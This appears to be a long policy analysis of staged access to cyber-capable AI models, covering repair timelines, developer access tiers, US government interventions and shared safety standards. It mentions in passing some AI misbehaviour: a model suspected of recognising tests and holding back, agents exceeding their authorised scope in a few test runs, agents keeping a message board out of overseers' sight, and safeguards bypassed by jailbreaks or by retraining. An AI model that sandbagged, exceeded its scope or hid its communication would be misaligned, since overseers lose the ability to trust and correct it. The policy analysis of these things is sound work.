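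The investigation also had serious limits. OpenAI set its scope, which left out the earlier training incidents and the company's own response. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and state that the report discloses anything OpenAI removed that was important to those conclusions.

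Outside evaluators would be more useful before an incident than after one. OpenAI has since agreed to let four organisations study its models and safeguards from inside, although thezvi argues that their access falls short of what its chief executive promised. These evaluators can test the claims in a safety case while there is still time to change the training run. They cannot close a gate themselves, but OpenAI could give their findings more weight by committing to keep a gate closed until an evaluator has reported on each claim, and by publishing its reasons whenever it goes ahead against the evaluators' advice.

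## Deciding when to widen access

A model can pass all of a developer's internal checks and still be released to the public too early. In cybersecurity, restricting access is useful while defenders are still repairing flaws and attackers don't yet have an equally capable model. Once defenders have repaired most of the flaws, the restriction protects little. If attackers get an equally capable model before then, it mainly holds back honest users. The developer has to estimate when each of these will happen, although it controls neither.

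### The head start

Suppose, as an invented example, that a restricted model finds a batch of flaws on the day its tier opens, and defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every h days. After t days, the share still open is

0.5<sup>t/h</sup>

If an equally capable model becomes public after 120 days and the half-life h is 60 days, a quarter of the flaws are still open when attackers get the model. If the half-life is 180 days, about 63% are still open.

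| Half-life | Open after 60 days | Open after 120 days | Open after 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 90 days | 63% | 40% | 20% |
| 180 days | 79% | 63% | 45% |

Each extra month of restricted access is less useful when repairs are slow, even though slow repairs make the restriction look more necessary. Another 30 days is enough to repair 29% of the remaining flaws if their half-life is 60 days, but only 11% if it is 180. A developer facing slow repairs would often do better to pay for repairs, or to admit more people who can make them, than to extend the restriction. If a larger tier cut the half-life from 180 days to 90, the share of flaws still unrepaired on day 120 would fall from 63% to 40%. The developer would have to weigh this against the greater chance that an attacker takes over one of the added accounts.

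Real repairs are less regular than this. Maintainers fix some flaws in an afternoon, but other flaws remain for years in equipment that nobody updates. A repair protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so a hospital that is slow to update may be in more danger after the repair comes out than before. The half-life should therefore count installed repairs rather than published ones. After AISI's Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

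The head-start argument is much weaker in biology, where defenders have no list of flaws to work through. Delay helps there only if somebody uses the time, for example to develop vaccines or improve screening of DNA orders. A developer that wants to widen access to biological capabilities needs to rely mostly on its safeguards.

### Grounds for widening and for pulling back

| Ground | Widen access when | Narrow or revoke it when |
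|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Users have installed repairs for most of the serious flaws the model can find | Unrepaired flaws are piling up, or a new version finds many more |
| Safeguards | Outside testers with enough time fail to bypass them | Someone finds a bypass that others can copy |
| Misuse | Monitoring covers the whole tier and finds very little | An account attacks systems without permission, or the monitoring stops working |
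| Rivals | Attackers can already use an equal model | The rival model proves weaker than it looked, or its developer restricts it |

Toh and Jain would also make access depend on evidence. In their scheme, a system gets the broadest access its tier allows if it passes its danger tests, keeps usage records and has safeguards that survive attempts to train them away. Its incident history also counts. If people have shown they can remove the safeguards, the system may get only the narrowest access.

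Low misuse is the weakest of these grounds, because a developer sees only the misuse it detects. Few incidents in a restricted tier are also poor evidence of how the public would use the model. If none of 200 vetted organisations misuses a model, the true rate among similar organisations could still be as high as 1.5%, and the public has not gone through the same checks.

Developers can also misread rivals' progress. A rival's equally capable model is a poor reason to relax restrictions if good classifiers keep attackers from using that capability. Developers should compare their own model with the best one attackers can actually use for the task.

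OpenAI said it expanded Daybreak in August for a different reason, to reach trusted defenders before attackers could deploy similar AI (Shivam, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*). That justifies admitting more defenders quickly, but not giving everyone the same model. Governments can also set the timing, as the US government did when it delayed the general launch of GPT-5.6.

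When a developer restricts access, it should match the restriction to the failure. It may need to close only one account if a tester is dishonest, but if a bypass works for anyone, it may need to tighten the safeguards for the whole tier or close the tier until it has a fix. The developer should write down what would trigger each restriction when it widens access, because thousands of customers may depend on the model by the time something goes wrong.

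### Flaws found, reported and repaired

Public figures on Project Glasswing cover discoveries much better than repairs. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, but does not say how many of these maintainers had received or repaired. Anthropic's later figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, for April to July, also counts discoveries.

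If partners had found all 129,000 flaws on the first day, about 32,000 would still be unrepaired after 120 days with a 60-day half-life, and about 81,000 with a 180-day half-life. We can't tell which half-life is more accurate from the number of flaws found, but anyone could estimate it if Anthropic published the dates when each flaw was reported and repaired. For instance, if defenders had repaired 30% of the flaws after 90 days, the half-life would be about 175 days.

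OpenAI has given more figures on repairs, but they don't yield a rate either. In April it said that its code scanner, Codex Security, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of the scanner's findings as fixed, and software had automatically detected more than 500,000 fixes, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). To calculate a repair rate, we would need to know how many findings there were and when the scanner made them.

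The fullest account covers OpenAI's work on Linux with GPT-6 Cyber, its newest permissive model. PCQuest's *From Firefox to Linux* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 that let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control. OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings, about a third of the 948, to the maintainers with proposed patches. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, only 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. The maintainers may already have been working on the rest, so the share disclosed is hard to interpret.

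Reports differ on how many of the flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) repeats a claim by the news site CyberScoop that the owners had patched everything OpenAI reported. PCQuest reports that Mozilla released fixes for many, but not all, of 81 serious Firefox flaws, and gives no count of Linux fixes. A developer should not treat the flaws as fixed until the maintainers confirm that all of them have been patched.

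The Vanguard USA also cites a cost of $1.2 million for the Linux search, or about $1,300 per flaw with a working exploit. At that price, companies can find flaws faster than maintainers can review the patches. A developer that subsidises the search but not the repairs may leave more known flaws unfixed when attackers gain similar capabilities.

### Glasswing's expansion in June

In June 2026, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join the nearly 50 already in Glasswing. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the new organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, telecommunications and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

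Anthropic based this expansion on the damage an attack could do. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not claim that the first partners had finished their repairs or that a rival had caught up.

The order of admission made sense. Many of the first partners, such as Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, write software that other organisations depend on, so they could start on repairs that would protect everyone. Power companies and hospitals have to install those repairs and find the flaws in their own systems. They also tend to update slowly, so there is a case for admitting them less than two months after the software makers.

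Anthropic also said it would not release Mythos-level capabilities widely until it had "highly robust safeguards". Within about a week, it released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers, 63 days after the launch of Mythos Preview. Even if the flaws found on the first day had a half-life of 60 days, 48% of them would still have been open by then. With a half-life of 180 days, 78% would have been. The head start alone could not have justified the release, so its safety depended on the classifiers.

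### From GPT-6 Cyber to GPT-6.2

*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers on 5 November because it feared the model could make attacks much more powerful if misused. Twelve days later, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on general sale. PYMNTS said the new models had "comparable capabilities" and warned that a model able to find and exploit flaws was now available to anyone probing a bank's customer portal.

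If OpenAI had really sold the restricted tool to everyone, defenders would have had a 12-day head start. With a 60-day half-life, 87% of the flaws would still have been open at the end of it. So it matters whether the capabilities were the same and whether ordinary customers could use them.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol probably had similar underlying abilities to GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI rates all three as Critical. In the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls Astra and Sol "the most capable models we’ve released for cybersecurity tasks". That doesn't settle whether they are better than GPT-6 Cyber, because OpenAI may not have been counting a model that only a few customers could use.

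Outside tests leave room for doubt about GPT-6.2 Astra's cybersecurity ability. AISI placed it at the frontier, but Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. That comparison matters because GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for authorised vulnerability research, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI says this training made it better than GPT-6 Astra at most cyber tasks, even those that GPT-6 Astra doesn't refuse. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

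If Irregular is right, GPT-6.2 Astra is probably somewhat weaker than GPT-6 Cyber at such work. But thezvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of its tests and held back. "Comparable" fairly describes what the models could do without safeguards.

Ordinary customers get much less than that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with professional work, coding and science. According to the Romanian report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it added filters for certain cybersecurity requests because Astra had become much better at finding and exploiting flaws. Only the smaller group with separate approval for Daybreak Red gets fewer cyber refusals, according to the system card. OpenAI also adjusted when both models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak.

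An earlier test suggests how much difference such restrictions make. In August, OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins. Shivam reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI built it on, completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards. The test did not measure how well Sol's safeguards would hold up against someone determined to bypass them, and such bypassing is the main remaining danger of selling a Critical model. A bank should prepare for attackers who manage it, but PYMNTS was wrong to suggest that anyone could buy the restricted capabilities.

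The 12-day gap is also misleading because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra broadly on 3 September and rated it Critical, as its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms. Android Central says that version allows secure code review but blocks exploit writing. Customers could therefore buy a Critical model with safeguards two months before vetted teams got GPT-6 Cyber. In late November, GPT-6.2 also reached the ordinary chat on paid ChatGPT plans. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish report, says the chat version has safeguards meant to match those of Astra and Sol, and refuses slightly more legitimate requests than before.

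#### Widening inside Daybreak

NDTV reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber for selected Daybreak Red customers, it opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all the vetted teams in Daybreak Red on the same day. It planned to give the rest GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks. Keeping the newest model in a small tier while its predecessor moves to a larger one is sensible, because defenders can use the older model while they wait.

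One piece of evidence for widening access was that GPT-6 Cyber stays within its authorised scope more reliably than GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's tests without deployment safety instructions, it exceeded that scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. But a tier of professional testers can easily produce 1,000 runs, and at a 0.07% failure rate there is still about a 50% chance that at least one exceeds its scope. PCQuest reports no such failures when the instructions were on, so OpenAI should require customers to keep them on.

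Researchers in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, have gained less. The Vanguard USA cites complaints in TechCrunch that Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. In the August test, Sol completed only 2% of the advanced requests through Blue, barely more than for the public. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a request for a tool to bypass the protection on passwords stored on a Mac, which Sol refused through Blue but GPT-5.6-Cyber helped with. These refusals are deliberate, because OpenAI designed Blue for work such as code review and malware analysis. They will become harder to justify as attackers get better alternatives.

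### Why open weights are different

A developer that hosts its model can reverse a decision to widen access, but it can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded. Even if it takes down the download page, existing copies keep working and their owners can share them.

Tests of the original model don't cover modified copies. Toh and Jain cite a study in which about 100 training examples were enough to undo a model's safety training, and another in which even harmless training data weakened it. People can also combine the model with others, compress it to run on cheaper machines, or give it tools and let it work as an agent. Nobody has to test the resulting system before using or sharing it.

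Suppose a developer runs 299 tests without a success and concludes that its model completes a dangerous attack less than 1% of the time. Someone then trains a copy of the model on recent exploits and gives it better hacking tools. The 1% limit no longer applies, because it came from testing a different system. Customers can make similar changes to a hosted model if the developer lets them retrain it, but the developer can detect the abuse and cut off access.

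Open weights also have benefits that no hosted tier fully replaces. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can repeat each other's work, outsiders can audit the model without asking permission, and people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Publishing weights makes everyone less dependent on a few companies, which partly answers the complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI choose the winners.

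In 2024 a US government report found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act if they became more capable. Toh and Jain would keep weights open for teaching models and many research models, and closed for frontier models. This division is reasonable as long as someone keeps reassessing which models are too dangerous to release openly, because a model that was too dangerous to publish in April 2026 may, a year later, add little to what attackers already have.

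### How long a tier can last

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, open-weight models should match GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, on those tasks between early January and early April 2027. Fakti reports that AISI also warned after the Zero Energy test that comparable cyber capabilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027.

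The lag is estimated from tests, and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. On a saturated test, an open-weight model can match the best models' scores without matching their ability, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. But testing an open-weight model as published may understate what attackers could do after retraining it, which makes the lag look longer than it is. The estimate also describes past releases, and the lag would grow if more developers of strong models kept their weights private. Alibaba, for example, offers its new Qwen4-Max only through an API, according to TecAdmin.

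Even an equal score wouldn't mean that attackers could immediately use the model against a well-defended company. Mathur quotes AISI's list of the remaining barriers: attackers have to get past the model's safeguards and monitoring, gain a first foothold in the network, and avoid or outpace its defenders. Open weights remove only the first of these barriers.

With a lag of four months, defenders would need to halve the number of unfixed flaws about every 36 days to close nine in ten before an equally capable open-weight model arrived. With a lag of seven months, they would need to halve it about every 63 days. Either pace would be hard for hospitals and water companies that can't easily shut down their systems to install updates. And because each new model may find flaws that its predecessor missed, defenders have to start again with every major release.

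A developer should therefore treat a cyber tier as a delay of some months. Once an open-weight model matches the restricted one, the case for relaxing limits is strongest for vetted defenders, because their attackers no longer face those limits. Public access can wait a little longer, because running a large open-weight model takes hardware and skill that some criminals lack.

A developer could choose the date by testing each major open-weight release, with refusals removed, on the same tasks that led it to restrict its own model. It shouldn't rely on the average lag. If an open model still fails most of those tasks after seven months, the developer has reason to keep the tier closed. If one succeeds after three months, waiting a fourth would only delay access for defenders.

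## When a government decides who gets access

A government may want a different release date from the one a developer has chosen. In June 2026, the US government intervened in two releases within two weeks. It barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released, and it asked OpenAI to start GPT-5.6 with a small group of customers. The interventions came just after President Trump signed an order meant to keep this kind of review voluntary.

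### What the June order provides

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It introduces the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose hacking abilities pass a threshold, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

Officials set the threshold through a classified benchmarking process, which the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments develop together. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. It is unclear whether this means setting the threshold, deciding which models are covered, or both. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the law firm Latham & Watkins expects that developers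 will have to ask the government whether their models are covered.

The order tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

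News reports disagreed about when the government gets early access. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* put it up to 30 days before release to the public. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) put it 30 days before release to any other organisation. The second report is closer to the order's text, which gives the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The public gets the model after those partners, and the order does not set the length of the partner stage. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then limited the model to partners for 63 days (the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5), the public would get it 93 days after the government did. The order does not cover a developer that plans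 no partner stage.

The 30-day limit applies to the government's early access, not to a decision, and the order doesn't state what happens if officials dislike what they find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut from 90 days in an earlier draft because developers could fit a 30-day review around their other preparations. He also wrote that the framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", but the order doesn't include that restriction, so developers can't rely on it.

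Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Officials could use this freedom to include organizations that a company choosing its own partners might overlook. Elsewhere in the order, Trump tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. But without criteria, a hospital that is refused access can't tell whether officials judged it unsafe or never considered it.

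### Two interventions in June

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control law | A request, with no legal power cited |
| Stated reason | National security | Security, while officials built the framework |
| Evidence made public | Anthropic's account of a report by Amazon researchers | OpenAI's own test results |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody for two weeks, then about 100 US companies and agencies (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 companies |
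| Outcome | Controls withdrawn on 30 June, after 18 days | General release on 9 July, after 13 days |

#### The order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the models' release. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its older models available.

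Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had described only verbally a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, so blocking Fable would not have kept this ability from anyone. This comparison is good evidence against the order, but Anthropic ran it and had a great deal to gain from the result.

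The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. One rule the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country.

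It is harder to say whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Fable's users send prompts and get answers without ever seeing the weights or source code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that users can still copy the model through distillation. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also challenged the idea that access to a model is a release.

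Members of Congress asked about the department's authority in a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Trump's order of 2 June did not prevent any of this. It stops officials from using that order as authority for a licensing scheme but leaves their powers under other laws intact. Commerce could therefore impose a licence requirement under export law ten days after the president set up a voluntary process, without contradicting him. Developers should not assume that "voluntary" in the June order rules out mandatory licensing under other laws.

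Access came back in steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fable returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but restoring it first fits the ordinary logic of tiers, since officials knew who its users were.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. These promises seem useful, and several extend work Anthropic was already doing with the government. But Anthropic made them while the government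 was keeping the company's best products off the market, so they are weak evidence of what a company would volunteer.

#### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied the next day. The limit applied to the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, a fast model that costs a fifth as much as Sol, the flagship.

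Accounts differ on who chose the customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the roughly 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean that officials saw a list and raised no objection. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the names or kinds of organisation involved. A security company left out of the preview could not find out whether its competitors were in it.

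In OpenAI's own tests, Sol fell below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI said that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI might have chosen a staged launch without the government's request, though probably a broader one.

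When GPT-5.6 went on general release, a White House official denied that the government had cleared it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide the timing (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That may be legally correct, but OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's public model was still offline on the government's orders, so refusing would have been risky.

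### The framework since August

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the White House decided to share the framework itself, which is unclassified, only with companies that may take part. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

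Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Sources told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either of the last two terms (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). "National security risks" could cover much more than the hacking abilities in Trump's order, and developers would have to guess what else counts.

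The framework also excludes open models, although a review before release would be more useful for them than for hosted models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

Keeping the framework secret favours the companies that officials showed it to. Nolan (2026) relays critics' warning that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the text published. Even the companies that saw the framework may not know its rules well, because they are essentially relying on memory of what officials showed them, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The article also says the framework has no process for companies to report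 publicly when an unreleased model causes harm, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

Developers have since released several stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. There appears to be no public record of whether the government reviewed them under the framework or asked for changes. The government still helps decide who gets the most restricted access, since Anthropic reviews every application for its top cyber tier with the government. The White House Accord of September instead covers the companies' own controls and audits, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

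The public may also learn less from government tests than it used to. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press (AP) article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence. Others fear that political appointees could soften its findings, which outsiders would struggle to notice if the centre no longer publishes them.

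### Arguments over the government's role

Officials have given few details of their national security case, but the general argument is strong. A developer earns money from a release and doesn't see the intelligence that would show which attackers are waiting for it. If a release is stopped for two weeks, the company can later recover most of the money it loses, but nobody can undo an attack on a power grid. Even when it protested the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

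The action against Fable was a poor use of that power. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so a ban on foreign nationals did not match the reported danger. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, went further and claimed the action had no factual basis. That is a slight overstatement, because Amazon's researchers had found a real way around the safeguards, even if it gave users nothing new.

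OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 preview a short-term step and wrote that this kind of government selection process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI's own restricted tiers also keep tools from many of these people, but a company's tier usually covers the dangerous capability, while the June request held back three general-purpose models from nearly everyone.

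The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, worries that decisions about access are moving out of open politics. Events since June support this concern. The US Commerce Department acted through a confidential letter, which became public only because Bloomberg published it. OpenAI's first customers remain unnamed, the White House has withheld the framework, and Congress passed no law about any of these matters.

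#### Users in allied countries

The order against Fable and Mythos made no exception for allies. Gizmodo notes that it applied worldwide, and that Trump arrived at the G7 summit in France three days after Commerce sent it. The definition of a foreign national included organisations incorporated outside the United States. On the day of Trump's executive order, Anthropic had invited organisations from more than 15 countries into Project Glasswing. Ten days later, a power company in an allied country needed a licence to use Mythos 5, just as one in Russia did. As worded, the ban also covered AISI, which had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards.

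Allied users also waited longer. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations, and in September Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 the same way. This is hard to justify on security grounds alone. A French hospital and an American one often run the same software, and a flaw the French hospital finds and reports gets fixed for both. Officials could fairly answer that they know less about foreign organisations and have less power to punish them for misuse. An allied government could address both concerns by vouching for its own hospitals and utilities and agreeing to investigate any abuse. The rule Commerce cited already distinguishes between countries, so the department had a template for a narrower order.

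Until such an arrangement exists, a hospital outside the United States should assume that it could lose a restricted American model in an evening. It can keep a backup for urgent work, either an older model or an open-weight one on its own machines.

### What a sound procedure would need

The government should first publish the test it applies, including the harm, the baseline and the pass mark. It has good reason to keep the tasks secret, because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. For a jailbreak, the natural test is how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, which Anthropic already rates. Officials could have checked this in the Fable case by giving the same task to a few other models before sending the letter.

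A deadline needs to come with a consequence for missing it. In a review before release, the developer could be allowed to release the model on day 30 unless a named official has objected in writing. An emergency order could lapse after seven days unless the government renews it with reasons. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to give reasons for keeping the controls by 19 June, instead of leaving them in place until the 30th. However, an understaffed agency could miss the review deadline, and a dangerous model would be released by default. Allowing one extension would reduce that risk, as would a testing centre with a budget of more than $10 million a year.

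Explaining an access decision helps with safety as well as fairness. If Commerce had given Anthropic the Amazon report with the letter, the company could have begun work on the new classifier that evening. The government should give the developer the full technical evidence and publish a summary that leaves out how to repeat the attack.

A developer also needs someone to appeal to. Courts can rule on whether access is an export, but they are slow, and the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A small panel of technical experts with security clearances could hear both sides within days. It should be able to narrow an order as well as cancel it. In June, it might have left Fable on sale with the disputed coding tasks blocked, which would have dealt with the reported problem with far less disruption to users. Organisations that officials reject as trusted partners should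 also be able to appeal, which would require published criteria.

Trump's order deals best with trade secrets. It makes the government's early access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. Companies will share unreleased models only if they trust those rules, so a sound procedure should keep them and add penalties for officials who pass a developer's secrets to a competitor. Trade secrets don't justify hiding the procedure. After each review, the government could publish the model's name, the dates, whether it asked for a restriction and when that restriction ends, without revealing to competitors how the model works.

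## Writing a safety standard that several developers share

A government review covers one developer's model at a time. If that developer restricts a capability that another sells without restrictions, attackers can buy it from the other developer. The first developer loses customers, and the public is hardly any safer.

An invented example shows why companies may not solve this on their own. Two developers have equally good hacking models. Each earns $100 million a year if both sell to everyone, and $85 million if both sell only to vetted users. If only one restricts its model, it loses some customers and earns $70 million, while its rival earns $120 million. If either sells to everyone, attacks cost each company $30 million in lawsuits and lost trust. The table gives one developer's earnings after that cost, in millions of dollars.

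| | Rival restricts | Rival sells freely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restricts | 85 | 40 |
| Developer sells freely | 90 | 70 |

Each developer earns more by selling freely, whatever its rival does, so both do so and earn 70 each. If both restricted their models, they would earn 85 each. A shared standard could get both to do this, as long as each expects the other to follow it.

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their hacking models in 2026 without a shared standard, so companies can resist this pressure. But because an attacker needs access from only one careless developer, the pressure grows each time another developer reaches the same capability.

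### The parts of a standard

A shared standard has to specify the thresholds at which restrictions begin, the tests for those thresholds, the minimum safeguards for each tier, the rules for vetting users and reporting incidents, and the procedure for changing any of these. The latest edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) shows how far 12 developers' published policies agree, but it predates the cyber programmes of 2026 and uses a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

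| Part | What the 12 policies contain | How close they are |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Nine set capability thresholds | Close on subjects, far apart on levels |
| Tests | Seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities; nine address when or how often to test | Similar aims, no common test |
| Safeguards | All 12 include safeguards for released models | Very different in strength |
| Vetting | A few mention trusted or verified users | Hardly developed |
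| Incidents | METR does not list reporting as a common element | Far apart |
| Change | All 12 provide for updates | Each company changes its own policy |

The companies mostly worry about the same harms, but they set different thresholds for them. Eleven policies cover biological or chemical weapons, and at least ten cover cyberattacks. Magic, a developer of coding models, sets one of its cyber thresholds at a tenfold cut in what a malicious expert spends to find zero-days. One of Meta's requires a model to break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human guidance, for much less than the black market charges. A model that cut the expert's costs tenfold but still needed the expert's guidance would cross Magic's threshold but not Meta's.

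At the time of METR's comparison, xAI had no such threshold for hacking. It relied on its basic refusal policy because outside assessors rated its models below a human professional.

A shared standard would have to specify the tasks, the token budget and the number of runs. If developers agreed only to test thoroughly, they could still use different token budgets, which would affect the scores.

Safeguards vary even more, and two companies can both truthfully claim to have them while meeting very different standards. xAI accepts its models answering up to one in 20 restricted questions in biology and chemistry. If each attempt were independent, someone who asked 14 such questions would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, intends the highest safeguard level in its policy to withstand state-backed attackers.

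Vetting is the least developed part of the written policies. Anthropic's old policy called for criteria on when to give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, and for proof that other controls would compensate. Microsoft's mentions releasing a model to trusted users first, and Google DeepMind's lists user verification as one possible safeguard. None of the passages METR quotes explains who qualifies. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI now have similar rules on identity, sign-in and permission to test, and a shared standard could start from these.

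Incident reporting matters because developers often share a weakness without knowing it. If OpenAI had told other developers about the agents' message board it found in May, they could have checked their own test environments for the same weakness.

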